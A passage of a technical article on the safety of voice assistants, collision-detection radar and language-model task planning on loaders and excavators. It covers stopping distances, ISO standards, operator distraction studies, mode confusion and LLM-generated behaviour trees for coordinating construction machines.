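The alert recommends staying out of the machine's reach until it is in emergency stop mode or its power is off. Either would probably have prevented this movement. Cutting the power is the stronger measure, because under ISO 13850 an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. Another safeguard would be a switch that the operator has to hold down for the joysticks to respond, so that bumping one would not move the machine.

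The other operator had 23 years in construction but only five days on his machine. He was standing between it and the wall of an excavation, pressing a breaker harder into concrete, when the front outrigger lifted off the ground. The machine shifted forward and the outrigger came down on his foot. He used the controller to raise it and free himself. If he had pressed the emergency stop instead, the outrigger would have stayed on his foot until someone reset the stop or lifted the machine another way.

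The state's findings are preliminary, and the alert mentions no voice assistant in either case. None of the accident reports or statistics cited here identifies one as a factor. This is weak evidence that voice assistants are safe, because the products are new and an investigator would need a record of the request to learn that a misheard word preceded a movement. The Washington cases do show that an accidental input can move a machine with someone in its path, and that an experienced operator can skip the step that would have blocked it.

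### Why a spoken "stop" can only be a supplement

A machine keeps travelling at full speed until the stop command takes effect, and then needs more distance to brake. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the total delay and $a$ the deceleration, the distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

In this example, a loader travelling at 12 km/h (3.33 metres a second) brakes at 3 metres a second squared. The assumed delays for a spoken stop command are one second for the operator to react, half a second to say the word, and one second for the software and controllers to act on it.

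| How the operator stops the loader | Assumed delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the joystick | 1 second | 5.2 metres |
| Says "stop" | 2.5 seconds | 10.2 metres |
| Says "stop", is not understood, and repeats it | 5 seconds | 18.5 metres |

Braking accounts for less than 2 metres of the stopping distance in every row. The machine travels the rest during the delay before braking, so better brakes would barely help an operator who relies on speech.

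An operator looking the other way may take longer than one second to react. In an example of how to document a warning system, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2023) allows the operator 2.5 seconds to act. With that reaction time, an operator using the joystick would travel 10.2 metres before stopping, and one using speech would travel 15.2 metres.

Stopping the machine by voice makes even less sense with Bobcat's push-to-talk button, because an operator who can press the button can usually centre the joystick with the same hand. A wake word removes the button but adds the time it takes to say "Hey Cat". Neither method would qualify as an emergency stop device under ISO 13850, which defines one as a manually operated control.

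A spoken "stop" can still be useful as an extra. It might end an automatic function that no joystick is driving, or help an operator whose hand is trapped. The assistant should act on it without asking for confirmation, because an unwanted stop usually wastes only a few seconds, while the machine could move several metres before the operator confirms. But the machine has to be safe enough even when the microphone is broken.

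### When the machine overrules the operator

The optional radar on Bobcat's Pro loaders lets the machine override the operator. It detects people and objects behind the loader and can slow or stop it while the operator is still trying to back up. Bobcat's camera system, 360 People Detection, detects people all around the loader but only alerts the operator, according to Recreation Management.

In DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Bobcat Smart Loaders Boost Productivity* (2026), Joel Honeyman, Bobcat's vice president of global innovation, gave two reasons for automatic stopping. He said operators often work in tight spaces, and that Bobcat would need the feature if it ever ran a loader without an operator. The second reason is about future products, but the first is persuasive because a warning needs much more room than an automatic stop.

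ISO divides the distance into stages. The system detects the object and assesses the risk, then the operator or the machine acts, and the machine brakes. A further margin covers measurement errors and any extra clearance the site wants. ISO's example allows 0.3 seconds for detection and assessment, followed by the operator's 2.5 seconds. For the loader at 12 km/h, a warning system must therefore detect a person at least

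$$3.33 \times 2.8 + 1.9 = 11.2 \text{ metres}$$

away, before adding the margin. If the machine can start braking by itself 0.2 seconds after the assessment, which is an assumed figure, the distance falls to 3.5 metres. In a yard 10 metres across, a warning system set for 11 metres would sound almost constantly, and one set for 4 metres would sound too late.

Bobcat doesn't explain in its announcements why its cameras only alert the operator, but there are plausible reasons. Ground workers often stand beside a loader without being in its path, and stopping for each of them would make the loader hard to use. Its path is also harder to predict when it turns on the spot, because the corners sweep sideways. Automatic braking is riskier when the loader is driving forward, because a full bucket already pulls it forward over its front wheels and sudden braking adds to that pull. Braking while reversing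 works against the pull.

The ISO 21815 series covers collision warning and avoidance for earth-moving machinery. Its published part on forward and reverse travel covers slowing, stopping and blocking motion. The part on swinging, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (November 2026), covers warning the operator or blocking a swing before it begins, but not automatic braking during the swing. It therefore does not protect a ground worker who steps into the bucket's path after the machine's upper body has started to turn. A further part, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, covers skid turning and counter-rotation, but ISO lists it as a draft. None of these parts covers steering around a person, so a machine that follows them only slows down or stays still, which makes it easier for the operator to predict.

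Caterpillar has also used systems that block a machine before it starts moving. On its medium wheel loaders, the system prevents motion "in the instant a machine transitions from an inactive to an active state", a Caterpillar specialist says in Construction Equipment's *Caterpillar Adds Collision Warning to Wheel Loaders* (2025). On a Caterpillar compactor, the machine must have been stationary for at least two seconds for the block to apply, according to AsphaltPro's *Cat Detect Collision Mitigation System*. A mistaken block at that point delays the operator but doesn't jolt the machine or spill its load. However, it doesn't protect a person who walks behind a loader that is already reversing. Caterpillar's *Collision Mitigation System for Medium Wheel Loaders* also lists automatic emergency braking.

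Owners can add such protection to an existing machine. IronPros' *How AI, Machine Learning Tech Prevents Skid Steer Injuries, Deaths* describes Blaxtair, a camera system fitted to a Caterpillar 259D track loader, which can alert the operator or slow and stop the machine. This example qualifies Bobcat's claim in January that its radar was the "first and only system in development" for compact equipment that would actively slow or stop a machine. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2021) defines the messages that a separately installed device can send to make a machine slow down, stop or stay still. Such a device can also introduce new faults, so ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2022), the general part of the series, requires a risk assessment and forbids any reduction in the performance level of the machine's original safety controls.

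### False stops, missed people and the tests

A system designed to detect rare events will produce mostly false stops even if its error rate is low. Suppose a loader reverses 400 times a shift, a person is in danger in one reversal out of 4,000, and the system stops needlessly in 1 percent of reversals. The operator gets four false stops a shift and one justified stop every ten shifts, or 40 false stops for each justified one. At ten seconds each, the false stops waste only 40 seconds a shift.

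False detections do more harm by changing how operators respond to the system. ISO warns that they can cause alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many notifications start to ignore them, including the important ones. An operator can't ignore a stop, but may look for a way to switch the system off. Suppose a sensitive system catches 95 percent of the people in danger, but operators have it off 30 percent of the time. It then protects about 67 percent of them. A system that catches only 85 percent would protect more people if operators left it on, so it can be worth giving up some sensitivity to avoid false detections. On one of its object detection systems, Caterpillar changes the warning levels with the loader's speed to reduce nuisance alarms.

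Detection systems can also miss people. Caterpillar warns that its wheel-loader system may not detect people who are lying down or crouching, or when low light, rain, snow or fog impairs the cameras. Caterpillar's *People Detection* lists fast swings as another condition in which people may be missed. These conditions are ordinary on a jobsite, where a ground worker may crouch to join two pipes at dusk. Radar works better than cameras in darkness and dust, but it can miss an object that reflects too little of its signal. A missed person is in more danger if the operator has come to rely on the machine to stop and looks behind less often.

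The required tests are too limited to show how often this happens. ISO requires three runs under each test condition, on a hard, dry and nearly level surface, without rain or snow that would affect the result. A system that failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three runs under a given condition. The company that combines the machine and the detection system may also set the pass criteria. ISO does require a separate test for false stops, in situations chosen to trigger them. In the same document, it acknowledges that its procedures don't represent all conditions and describes the algorithms as "not yet mature and well understood".

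These are rules for testing and contain no results. Bobcat's announcements don't include the radar's rate of missed people or false stops. In January, Bobcat said customers who tested the prototype were already citing it as a reason to choose the company's equipment, which is evidence that they liked it. To show how well the prototype protects people, Bobcat would have to publish how many approaches it tested, with what objects and in what weather, and how often the loader stopped in time.

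### A bypass for close work

Some jobs require the operator to bring the machine close to an object that the system is designed to avoid. A loader may have to back up to a wall to clear the last of the snow, which it can't do if radar stops it 2 metres away. An operator who can't bypass the radar temporarily is likely to look for a way to disable it permanently.

ISO distinguishes two ways of suspending the protection. The operator can enter override mode only through a deliberate action, and it ends automatically once a set condition is met. Stand-by mode requires a password, a key or something similar to enter, and it lasts until an authorised person ends it. The system may not switch itself into either mode, and it must continuously show the operator which mode it is in.

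JLG's scissor lifts, which raise workers on a platform, offer a good model for overriding an automatic stop. On a lift with SkySense sensors, the operator can press a yellow button to move closer to an object inside the zone where the lift would normally stop. The lift then stays at creep speed and flashes an indicator, according to JLG. The low speed matters most because it shortens the stopping distance. With the same one-second reaction and braking as before, a machine moving at 1 km/h travels 29 centimetres before it stops, compared with 5.2 metres at 12 km/h.

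A loader's radar bypass could work the same way, but only while the operator holds the button down. Releasing the button would restore the protection, so nobody could forget to turn it back on. The emergency stop and interlocks would keep working during the bypass. Suspending the radar, like loosening a height limit, should require a button, not just speech, particularly because the person who loses the protection may not know about the request.

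It is less clear how Bobcat handles this. The concept version had an active setting that stopped the loader and a passive one that only sounded an alert, according to Equipment Journal's *Bobcat is bringing its latest tech to The Utility Expo*. Bobcat's *Jobsite Awareness* still says that detection systems can slow or stop the loader "depending on the system and mode". A passive setting that stays on after close work would be riskier than a button the operator has to hold down, because the next operator may expect the loader to stop when it is set only to sound an alert.

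## What the operator notices and misses

An operator can hold both joysticks and still forget that the radar only sounds an alert. Holding the controls is one part of paying attention, and Bobcat advertises that part when it promises automation "without taking hands off the controls". Heavy Equipment Guide's *Field report* (2026) went further, describing operators who make requests without taking "their eyes away from the job site". That is the reporter's wording, and Bobcat did not promise this in its January announcement.

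Researchers divide distraction into three kinds: visual, when people look away from their task; manual, when they take a hand off the controls; and mental, when they think about something else. Voice control removes most manual distraction, although Bobcat's microphone button still occupies a thumb or finger. The effect of voice control on visual and mental distraction is harder to judge, and most of the evidence comes from cars.

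### Speech compared with menus

While a vehicle is moving, using speech requires less looking away from the road than using a screen. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* reviews a study by Mehler and colleagues in which drivers of a Chevrolet and a Volvo called contacts and used the navigation system. The drivers looked away from the road longer and more often when they used the screen and buttons than when they spoke. However, they reported a higher workload with speech, and speech saved time only in the Chevrolet.

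Looking away from the road is more clearly linked to crashes than talking is. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that recorded people's everyday driving. Tasks that took drivers' eyes and hands raised the risk of a crash, while hands-free phone calls did not. Calls do slow drivers' reactions in laboratories, but on real roads drivers probably compensate by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation.

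The American road safety agency, NHTSA, recommends that a task on a built-in screen require no glance longer than 2 seconds and no more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. It has never published guidelines for voice systems. Searching a loader's menus could easily take more than 12 seconds, but operators stop the machine to do it. Voice control would let them make many of the same requests while moving, which could save time but add risk. It is easier to justify for functions that operators need on the move, such as the backup camera.

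### How long a request occupies the mind

Researchers often measure mental distraction with the detection-response task. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) explains that the driver gets a signal, such as a light or a vibration, every three to five seconds and responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. Slow or missing responses indicate that something else is using the driver's attention. The main drawback is that the test is itself an extra task and affects the driving.

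David Strayer's group at the University of Utah used this method in a series of studies for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. In the largest, *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), 257 people each drove one of ten 2015 car models around a residential route. The drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel and asked the car to call a contact, dial a number or tune the radio. The researchers combined the response data with the drivers' own ratings on a scale from 1 (just driving) to 5 (solving arithmetic problems while memorising words).

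In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III*, the voice systems averaged 3.34 for cognitive distraction, ranging from 2.37 in the best car to 4.57 in the worst. A typical phone conversation scores 2.3 on the same scale. But the task matters as much as the system. *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* (Cooper, Ingebretsen and Strayer, 2014) found that simple commands, such as adjusting the climate control, were only about as distracting as an audiobook. "Turn on the work lights" is probably similar, while asking about a fault code and following the answer is closer to a conversation.

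Recognition errors seem to add much of the load. In earlier experiments by the Utah group, an error-free dictation system, simulated by a researcher who secretly typed the driver's words, scored about 3. Apple's Siri scored above 4, which the researchers attributed to its errors and its need for exact phrasing. A noisy cab could therefore make an assistant more distracting as well as less accurate.

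Even after practising for five days and completing about 22 voice tasks on average, the drivers still responded 42 percent more slowly during a request than when they were just driving. The oldest drivers, aged 54 to 70, responded 18 percent more slowly than the youngest when just driving and 30 percent more slowly while using the voice system. Many drivers also looked at the display even though the tasks didn't require it, and spent less time looking at the road and mirrors.

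The result that attracted most attention was that drivers still responded more slowly up to 27 seconds after a request had ended. Strayer and colleagues sorted the responses into three-second intervals and fitted a curve to the average response time, which is roughly

$$T = 805 \times n^{-0.188} \text{ milliseconds,}$$

where $n$ is the number of the interval. This gives 805 milliseconds in the first three seconds and 533 milliseconds in the ninth interval, which ends at 27 seconds. More than half of the recovery happens by the third interval. A loader travelling at 12 km/h covers about 0.9 metres in the 0.27 seconds between the two values, so an operator is not helpless for half a minute after asking for a wiper. But 0.9 metres can decide whether a reversing loader reaches a ground worker, and the curve leaves out the signals that drivers missed altogether.

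### A newer assistant in a moving car

The Utah studies tested systems that are now more than ten years old, and language models don't require such exact phrasing. Monk and colleagues tested one, a pre-release version of Google's Gemini Live, in a 2025 Chevrolet on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 people to reach a target of 24. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and a device on the collarbone that vibrated every few seconds, and drove with an on-screen map throughout.

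| Task while driving | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following the map only | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds |
| One request to Gemini Live | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds |
| Conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds |
| Arithmetic and memory test | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds |

Talking to the assistant took about as much attention as a phone call, and the demand did not grow as the conversation went on. The Utah group rated phone calls as less demanding than most of the 2015 car systems, which suggests that newer assistants demand less attention than those systems did. The comparison is tentative because the Maryland drivers chose topics to chat about, while the Utah drivers had to get a number dialled.

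Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support safe use of such assistants in cars. Two of the five researchers work for Google, whose product they tested, and the test conditions favored the assistant. Participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week, the route avoided highways, and the researchers could leave out trials with unusually difficult traffic. They report no measurements from the seconds after a conversation ended, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the 27-second result.

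The single request is the closest match to how a loader operator would use an assistant, and it was the most visually demanding of the voice tasks. Drivers looked at the screen for 5.6 of the roughly 35 seconds it took, or about a sixth of the time. Some of this came from the two taps that opened the assistant, which a joystick button would avoid. But a loader operator would still have reason to look, because a glance at the display is the best way to check that the assistant has changed the right setting. At 12 km/h, a loader travels 2.3 metres during a 0.7-second glance.

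Drivers were poor judges of how much a task distracted them. The median driver gave the lowest possible mental effort rating to following the map, phone calls and Gemini Live, but drivers missed signals about 50% more often during phone calls and Gemini Live than while following the map. An operator may sincerely say that the assistant isn't distracting and still notice less while using it.

The percentages don't translate directly to a jobsite. Missing a faint vibration isn't the same as missing a person, and an operator can stop the machine before speaking, which a driver in traffic can't. But an operator has more people on foot within arm's reach of the machine than a driver on a quiet road does. None of the studies cited here measured where loader or excavator operators look, or how much they miss, while they talk to an assistant. An experiment in a fenced yard could measure both, with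 dummies in place of ground workers.

### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

People may not be ready to act even when their hands and eyes are in the right place. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The car appeared to drive itself reliably but needed supervision, and a person in the back seat was controlling it. The crash figure comes from two of the experiments, with 76 drivers.

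Each of the 76 drivers followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 3 seconds ahead. The test car gave no warning and did not brake. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and, whenever their attention drifted, reminded them to watch the road.

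In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same drivers' reactions in more detail. Nine of the 30 people who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't. Requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer any earlier either. About half of those who crashed never steered at all, and none of them braked.

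The drivers' expectations mattered more. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, while none of the 26 with low trust crashed. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced some of the answers. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that trusting drivers let the obstacle come closer because they were waiting for the car to react. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

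This doesn't mean that 28 percent of loader operators would drive into a wall, because the car was steering itself, whether or not the driver's hands were on the wheel, whereas a loader moves because its operator is pushing a joystick. Someone who is steering keeps matching what they see to what their hands do. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reviews evidence that automatic steering breaks this link and that drivers are less steady just after they take over. Grade assist falls in between, since the operator controls the stick while the system controls the boom.

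The mistaken expectation does carry over, particularly to functions that stop or limit the machine. An operator who has watched the radar stop the loader a hundred times may keep reversing towards a person it hasn't detected, expecting the loader to brake. An excavator operator who trusts a height ceiling may watch the boom approach a power line and wait for it to stop. If the boom tip is rising at 1 metre a second, waiting an extra 0.8 seconds lets it rise another 0.8 metres. Printing a detection system's limits in the manual is unlikely to prevent this, since 60 of the 76 drivers had received detailed classroom training on their systems' limits.

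### The drive mode from the last shift

An attentive operator can also be wrong about how the machine is set. Suppose someone clearing snow from an open car park asks the assistant for the Charged drive mode, then parks the loader still in that mode. The next morning, a colleague who has always used this loader in Balanced starts it in a narrow yard. The joysticks look and feel the same as usual, so the colleague pushes them as far as they would in Balanced, and the loader jumps backwards.

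Say that the push normally accelerates the loader at 1 metre a second squared, but at 2 in Charged. If the operator takes a second to react and the loader then brakes at 3 metres a second squared, the distance in Balanced is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1)(1)^2 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 3} = 0.67 \text{ metres.}$$

In Charged mode, the loader reaches 2 metres a second before it begins to brake, and travels 1.67 metres in total. It would hit a ground worker standing 1.5 metres behind it, but would stop in time in the other mode. These figures rest on assumed accelerations, since Bobcat's descriptions of the modes don't give any.

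This kind of mode confusion is also common in partly automated cars, whose drivers have trouble telling which mode the car is in, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. On a loader, a touchscreen can cause the same confusion as speech, whereas a lever with a hare at one end and a tortoise at the other shows the setting because it stays where the last operator put it. If one spoken sentence replaces three menus, operators will probably change the mode more often, and they'll have less reason to remember doing it.

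The simplest remedy is to have the loader return to Balanced whenever someone switches it off. Bobcat hasn't said whether its loaders do this after a spoken change. Resetting the mode every time the operator leaves the seat would be safer, but anyone who climbs out ten times a shift to move branches would soon resent having to ask for Charged each time. It makes more sense to reset the mode at engine shutdown and, after shorter breaks, to announce any setting other than Balanced when the operator lowers the seat bar. "Drive mode is Charged" takes about two seconds to say, and the operator hears it before the first push.

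Operators can easily miss an announcement when a radio is on, so the display should also keep showing the mode's name in letters large enough to read at a glance. For the sharpest mode, the loader could limit its speed until the new operator presses a button to accept the setting. The limit would have helped the operator in the narrow yard even if they had ignored the voice and the screen.

Only some settings should reset when the machine restarts. A height ceiling should stay in place, because clearing it without telling the next operator would remove a protection they may be relying on. Oil flow to an attachment should return to off. It hardly matters whether wipers and lights reset.

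### Too much trust and too many alarms

*Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes an American start-up that fits excavators with software, cameras and satellite positioning so that they can dig trenches by themselves. An operator can sit inside and supervise, or switch back to manual control. The agency warns that too much trust can make people complacent, while too little can lead them to neglect the technology. The company had occasionally met scepticism and even fear, which it said faded once clients had worked with the machine.

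Operators' fading fear is good for sales, but it doesn't show that they have the right amount of trust. The case study is based on interviews of up to an hour and a half with at most five people, all from the company, and includes no counts of operators' glances or missed hazards. It is useful for understanding how one supplier prepares a site but provides little evidence of how well operators supervise.

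Alarm fatigue can keep warnings from correcting an operator's misplaced trust. Suppose a camera system alerts an excavator operator once a minute because a crew is laying pipe nearby. Over a week of five eight-hour shifts, the operator hears 2,400 alerts, and only one calls for action. *Adaptive automation* notes that distracted drivers may decide to ignore the alerts they are given.

False warnings also annoy people who are already complying. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers complained of warnings to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. One driver's car braked from 80 miles an hour to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather, and the driver stopped using the automation for about a month. These individual accounts don't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the concern that needless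 stops will lead operators to switch off a loader's radar.

A voice assistant adds another sound competing for the operator's attention. If it is reading out a maintenance procedure when the people-detection alarm sounds, the operator has to separate the two over the noise of the engine. The assistant should fall silent for any safety alarm and shouldn't resume until the operator asks. It should also hold routine information, such as a remark about idle time, until the machine stops moving.

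### What people on the ground can see

Ground workers can't hear what the operator has asked for and, unlike the operator, have no display to check. Most spoken changes also leave no visible sign, so a loader in Charged mode looks the same as one in Balanced. Someone who has worked beside it all morning has learned how quickly it pulls away and how much room it needs, but one spoken command can make that knowledge wrong.

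Other cues can mislead ground workers. If the operator asks for more engine speed, the engine gets louder and a ground worker may think the loader is about to move. If the loader stays still, the worker may pay less attention to the same sound next time. An operator who nods while talking to the assistant could appear to be nodding to the person outside. With an excavator, a ground worker who has seen the boom stop at a ceiling all week may not know that the operator removed the ceiling that morning.

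The start-up in EU-OSHA's case study puts lights on the excavator to show its operating status and marks the edge of its digital work area with physical barriers. It also gives safety instruction to everyone on site, not just operators. These measures suit a machine that may start digging with nobody inside, because the people around it need to know whether a person or a computer is controlling it.

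Lights would be less useful for a voice assistant with 50 functions, because nobody on foot will learn a colour for each drive mode. People on foot need to know whether the machine can move and whether the operator has seen them. A single light could show whether the machine can move by indicating that the seat bar is up or the lockout lever is engaged. To know that the operator has seen them, the crew still needs an agreed hand signal and a rule that nobody approaches until the operator has given it and locked the controls. The operator can radio the crew before making a change that affects the space around the machine, such as a faster mode or a higher ceiling.

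### Watching the operator

Driver monitoring uses a camera to judge whether the operator is paying attention. Caterpillar's Driver Safety System, which came from mining and is now available on its construction machines, follows the operator's head and eyes. When it detects the operator falling asleep or looking away too much, it vibrates the seat and sounds an alarm. In Caterpillar's *If You Do It All, Can You Do It All Safely?*, the company's safety consultant Mitch Cowart recommends the system for jobs such as hauling loads for half a mile or more. He thinks it "probably isn't necessary" for work with a lot of reversing and changes of direction.

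That is unusually frank for a sales page, and it rules out most of what a skid-steer loader does. Detecting distraction with a camera is also harder on a loader. An operator who keeps looking sideways on a haul road has probably lost concentration, but one on a loader may be checking for a ground worker. A system that treated both alike would produce false alarms when the loader operator was being careful.

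More fundamentally, eye tracking can't show whether an operator who is looking at a hazard will respond to it. Every driver who crashed in the experiments by Victor and colleagues was looking at the obstacle, so a camera would have rated them attentive. A camera can catch sleep and long glances at a phone, but an operator who is composing a request in their head, or waiting for a radar stop that isn't coming, may look alert. Monitoring is worth having on long hauls, but it doesn't solve the problems that a voice assistant is most likely to create.

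### Putting information in the window

Bobcat has shown a concept for a transparent touchscreen built into the cab door or window, which could reduce the time operators spend looking down at a monitor. It can display camera views, collision alerts, machine data and the position of equipment on the site. If it always showed the current drive mode in one corner, the next operator would be more likely to notice that the machine was in Charged mode before moving off.

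Bobcat's Joel Honeyman called the display "a smarter window into the work". However, the operator also looks through the window to see people, and a camera image in the wrong place could cover one. The operator's eyes would still have to refocus from the ground to the glass and back, and an operator reading a number on the window isn't watching what is behind it. Victor's result applies here too, because an operator can face a hazard without understanding it. Bobcat presented the display as a concept and published no test of whether operators detect people sooner with it. Until someone runs such a test, the cautious choice is to show very little, such as the drive mode, any motion limit in force and a collision alert, and leave the fuel level and job costs on the monitor.

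### Training for failure

The start-up in EU-OSHA's study trains operators for two to three weeks, online or in person, and then certifies them. That is far more training than a short demonstration by a dealer, but the start-up's machine digs unaided. Operators of a loader with a voice assistant could learn the phrases in an afternoon. Learning when not to rely on the machine would take longer, and the Swedish drivers' classroom lessons suggest that explanation alone won't teach them this.

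Letting operators experience a failure seems more promising, although none of the studies described here tested it. In an empty, fenced yard, an instructor could change the drive mode without telling the trainee, who would have to find out which mode is active before moving. The instructor could also place a crouching dummy behind the loader at dusk and have the trainee reverse toward it repeatedly, ready to stop, until the radar fails to detect it.

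## Spoken instructions for whole tasks

When an operator says "turn on ride control", the voice assistant has to pick one function and one value. To carry out "load that truck", the machine has to work out which truck the operator means, find soil to dig, decide how many buckets the truck can take, and choose every movement of the arm. The operator approves the job beforehand, or watches it and steps in if something looks wrong, instead of controlling each movement with a joystick.

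Neither Bobcat nor Caterpillar has shown its assistant taking an instruction like this. Researchers and other companies are working on two designs that could. In one, a language model writes a plan from a fixed set of actions, and conventional controllers carry it out. In the other, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The design largely determines what an operator can check before the machine moves.

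### A plan built from fixed actions

*Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (2026) describes a household robot that uses the simplest form of the first design. A language model receives the transcribed command, a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings and a list of 12 skills. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", it combines three skills: move, find the object and grasp it. The model does not plan the gripper's path, because each skill has its own software for that.

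The list of skills limits the model to permitted actions, but the model may still put them in the wrong order or leave out a wait. Without a wait, a dump truck could drive under an excavator's arm while the arm is still swinging.

Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees*, addressed this problem with behaviour trees, which are structured plans of actions and the conditions for performing them. Their excavator had five skills: travelling, returning to a starting pose, digging and releasing soil, levelling, and gathering soil. The dump truck had two, travelling and dumping. The system works in these steps:

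1. A person writes an instruction, such as "Load the soil onto a dump truck."
2. A language model writes a list of actions. Each line names the skill, the machine, the place and any conditions that must hold first, with a short comment giving the reason. The truck may approach, for example, only when the excavator is in its starting pose.
3. The person reads the list and can ask for a correction in words.
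4. The language model converts the list into a behaviour tree for each machine, using a fixed template and stored paths and joint positions. The person can review the trees too.
5. Conventional software moves the machines. It keeps rechecking the conditions and interrupts an action if one of them stops being true.

The repeated checks are valuable because a site can change after someone approves the plan. But the software can react only to conditions in the plan. If none of those conditions concerns people, the plan will continue even when a ground worker walks behind the truck.

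The researchers tested 30 written instructions in a simulator, half for one machine and half for an excavator working with one or two dump trucks. An attempt succeeded only if the machines did what the instruction asked without colliding, waiting for each other forever or breaking a condition. A person could correct each of the two planning stages once.

| Language model | Success, one machine | Success, several machines | Planning time, several machines |
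|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 50 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 143 seconds |
| gpt-oss:120b | 93% | 7% | 368 seconds |
| gpt-oss:120b without human correction | 40% | 0% | Not reported |

The samples are small. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The success rates also include the effect of a careful reviewer's corrections. Tsutsumi and colleagues report uncorrected results only for gpt-oss:120b, whose success rate on single-machine tasks rose from 40 to 93 percent with the reviewer's help. An operator who approves plans out of habit would improve the rate much less.

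Claude's one failure came from an instruction to make four trips with two trucks, loading each truck twice per trip. The list of actions ran past 30 lines, and the model reached its output limit before writing the trees. This kind of failure is fairly safe if the software does not run incomplete plans. A complete plan with a missing wait is more dangerous because it looks finished.

The researchers also tried the method outdoors with a ZX200 excavator and an MST110CR dump truck. GPT-5 planned the job from the instruction "Excavate the soil once and transport it to the dumping site." The truck waited for the excavator to return to its starting pose, drove up, took the load, waited again for the arm to clear its path, and left to dump the soil. This shows that the method can work on real machines from instruction to dumping, but one job with one load is too little to estimate how often it would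 fail.

### Keeping the language model slow

Planning times of 50 seconds or more would be too slow for steering a bucket but may be acceptable for planning an afternoon's work. Du and Chan (2026) argue in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, that the model should supervise a faster controller. The model sets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while the controller, which engineers can verify, adjusts the machine every few milliseconds. They would keep the model out of the fast loop because it is slow, can answer the same request differently each time, and sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers.

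Du and Chan treat a wrong answer as a disturbance that the controller has to withstand. If $\delta$ is the error in the model's setting and $\Delta u$ is the resulting change in the controller's command, then

$$\|\Delta u\| \le L\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $L$ is a constant that describes how sensitive the controller is to its settings. A small error in the setting therefore causes only a small error in the command. This is reassuring if the model sets a digging depth 5 centimetres too low. It is no help if the model picks the wrong pile, because the controller will dig there smoothly and accurately. Even for small errors, the survey offers this reasoning as a design template, not a proof, and identifies the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

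### A model that outputs the movements

A vision-language-action model produces movement commands without the delay of writing a plan first. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one for robot arms. Separate parts of the model process the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state. The model combines the results and outputs a short series of movement commands, called a chunk. After the robot carries them out, the model can use new images to produce the next chunk. It runs at 32 hertz on a desktop graphics card, fast enough to react while the arm is moving.

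A controller trained on demonstrations can move well but ignore its instruction. If the driver in the recordings always dug at the nearest pile, the controller can imitate the driver perfectly without learning to use the target it is given. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation*, measured this problem on a simulated excavator digging soil. A version with no target input dug at the intended target in 4 percent of attempts. Marking the target on the camera image raised this to only 63 percent. It reached 96 percent after training that showed the same or nearly the same scene with different targets and the matching movements.

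Some designs combine learned movement with an explicit choice of task or target. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) separates choosing where to dig from the digging itself, on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator. *ExT* (2025) gives the learned controller a code for one of four tasks: digging, dumping, moving the arm, or abandoning a dig. The last is for when the bucket hits a hidden rock or pipe, and the controller has to detect the obstruction from the stalled arm, open the bucket and retreat. Retreating is sensible after hitting a rock, but a gas pipe may already be damaged, so the excavator would still need a separate depth limit above known pipes.

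### What Zoomlion and MAUM.AI showed

In November 2026, Zoomlion and Bobcat both presented machines that use vision-language-action models. Zoomlion demonstrated automated loading with its AI excavation robot at the bauma China fair. The company also claims that the robot can build walls, align pipes and place objects to within centimetres. Zoomlion attributes the precision to live camera feedback and a Steelwrist attachment, but does not report any error measurements. The spoken commands described in its announcement cover only information and cab comfort.

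UA.News' *Zoomlion unveils more than 60 electrified machines*, which draws on a report by Electrek, includes a broader claim from Zoomlion that its Zbrain platform can interpret language instructions for work and break a complex task into steps. The article describes an excavator without a cab, whereas the robot in Zoomlion's launch announcement has one. Before the fair, Zoomlion had also promised demonstrations by cabless mini excavators, so the two accounts may concern different machines. Neither account describes an excavator loading a truck after someone told it to.

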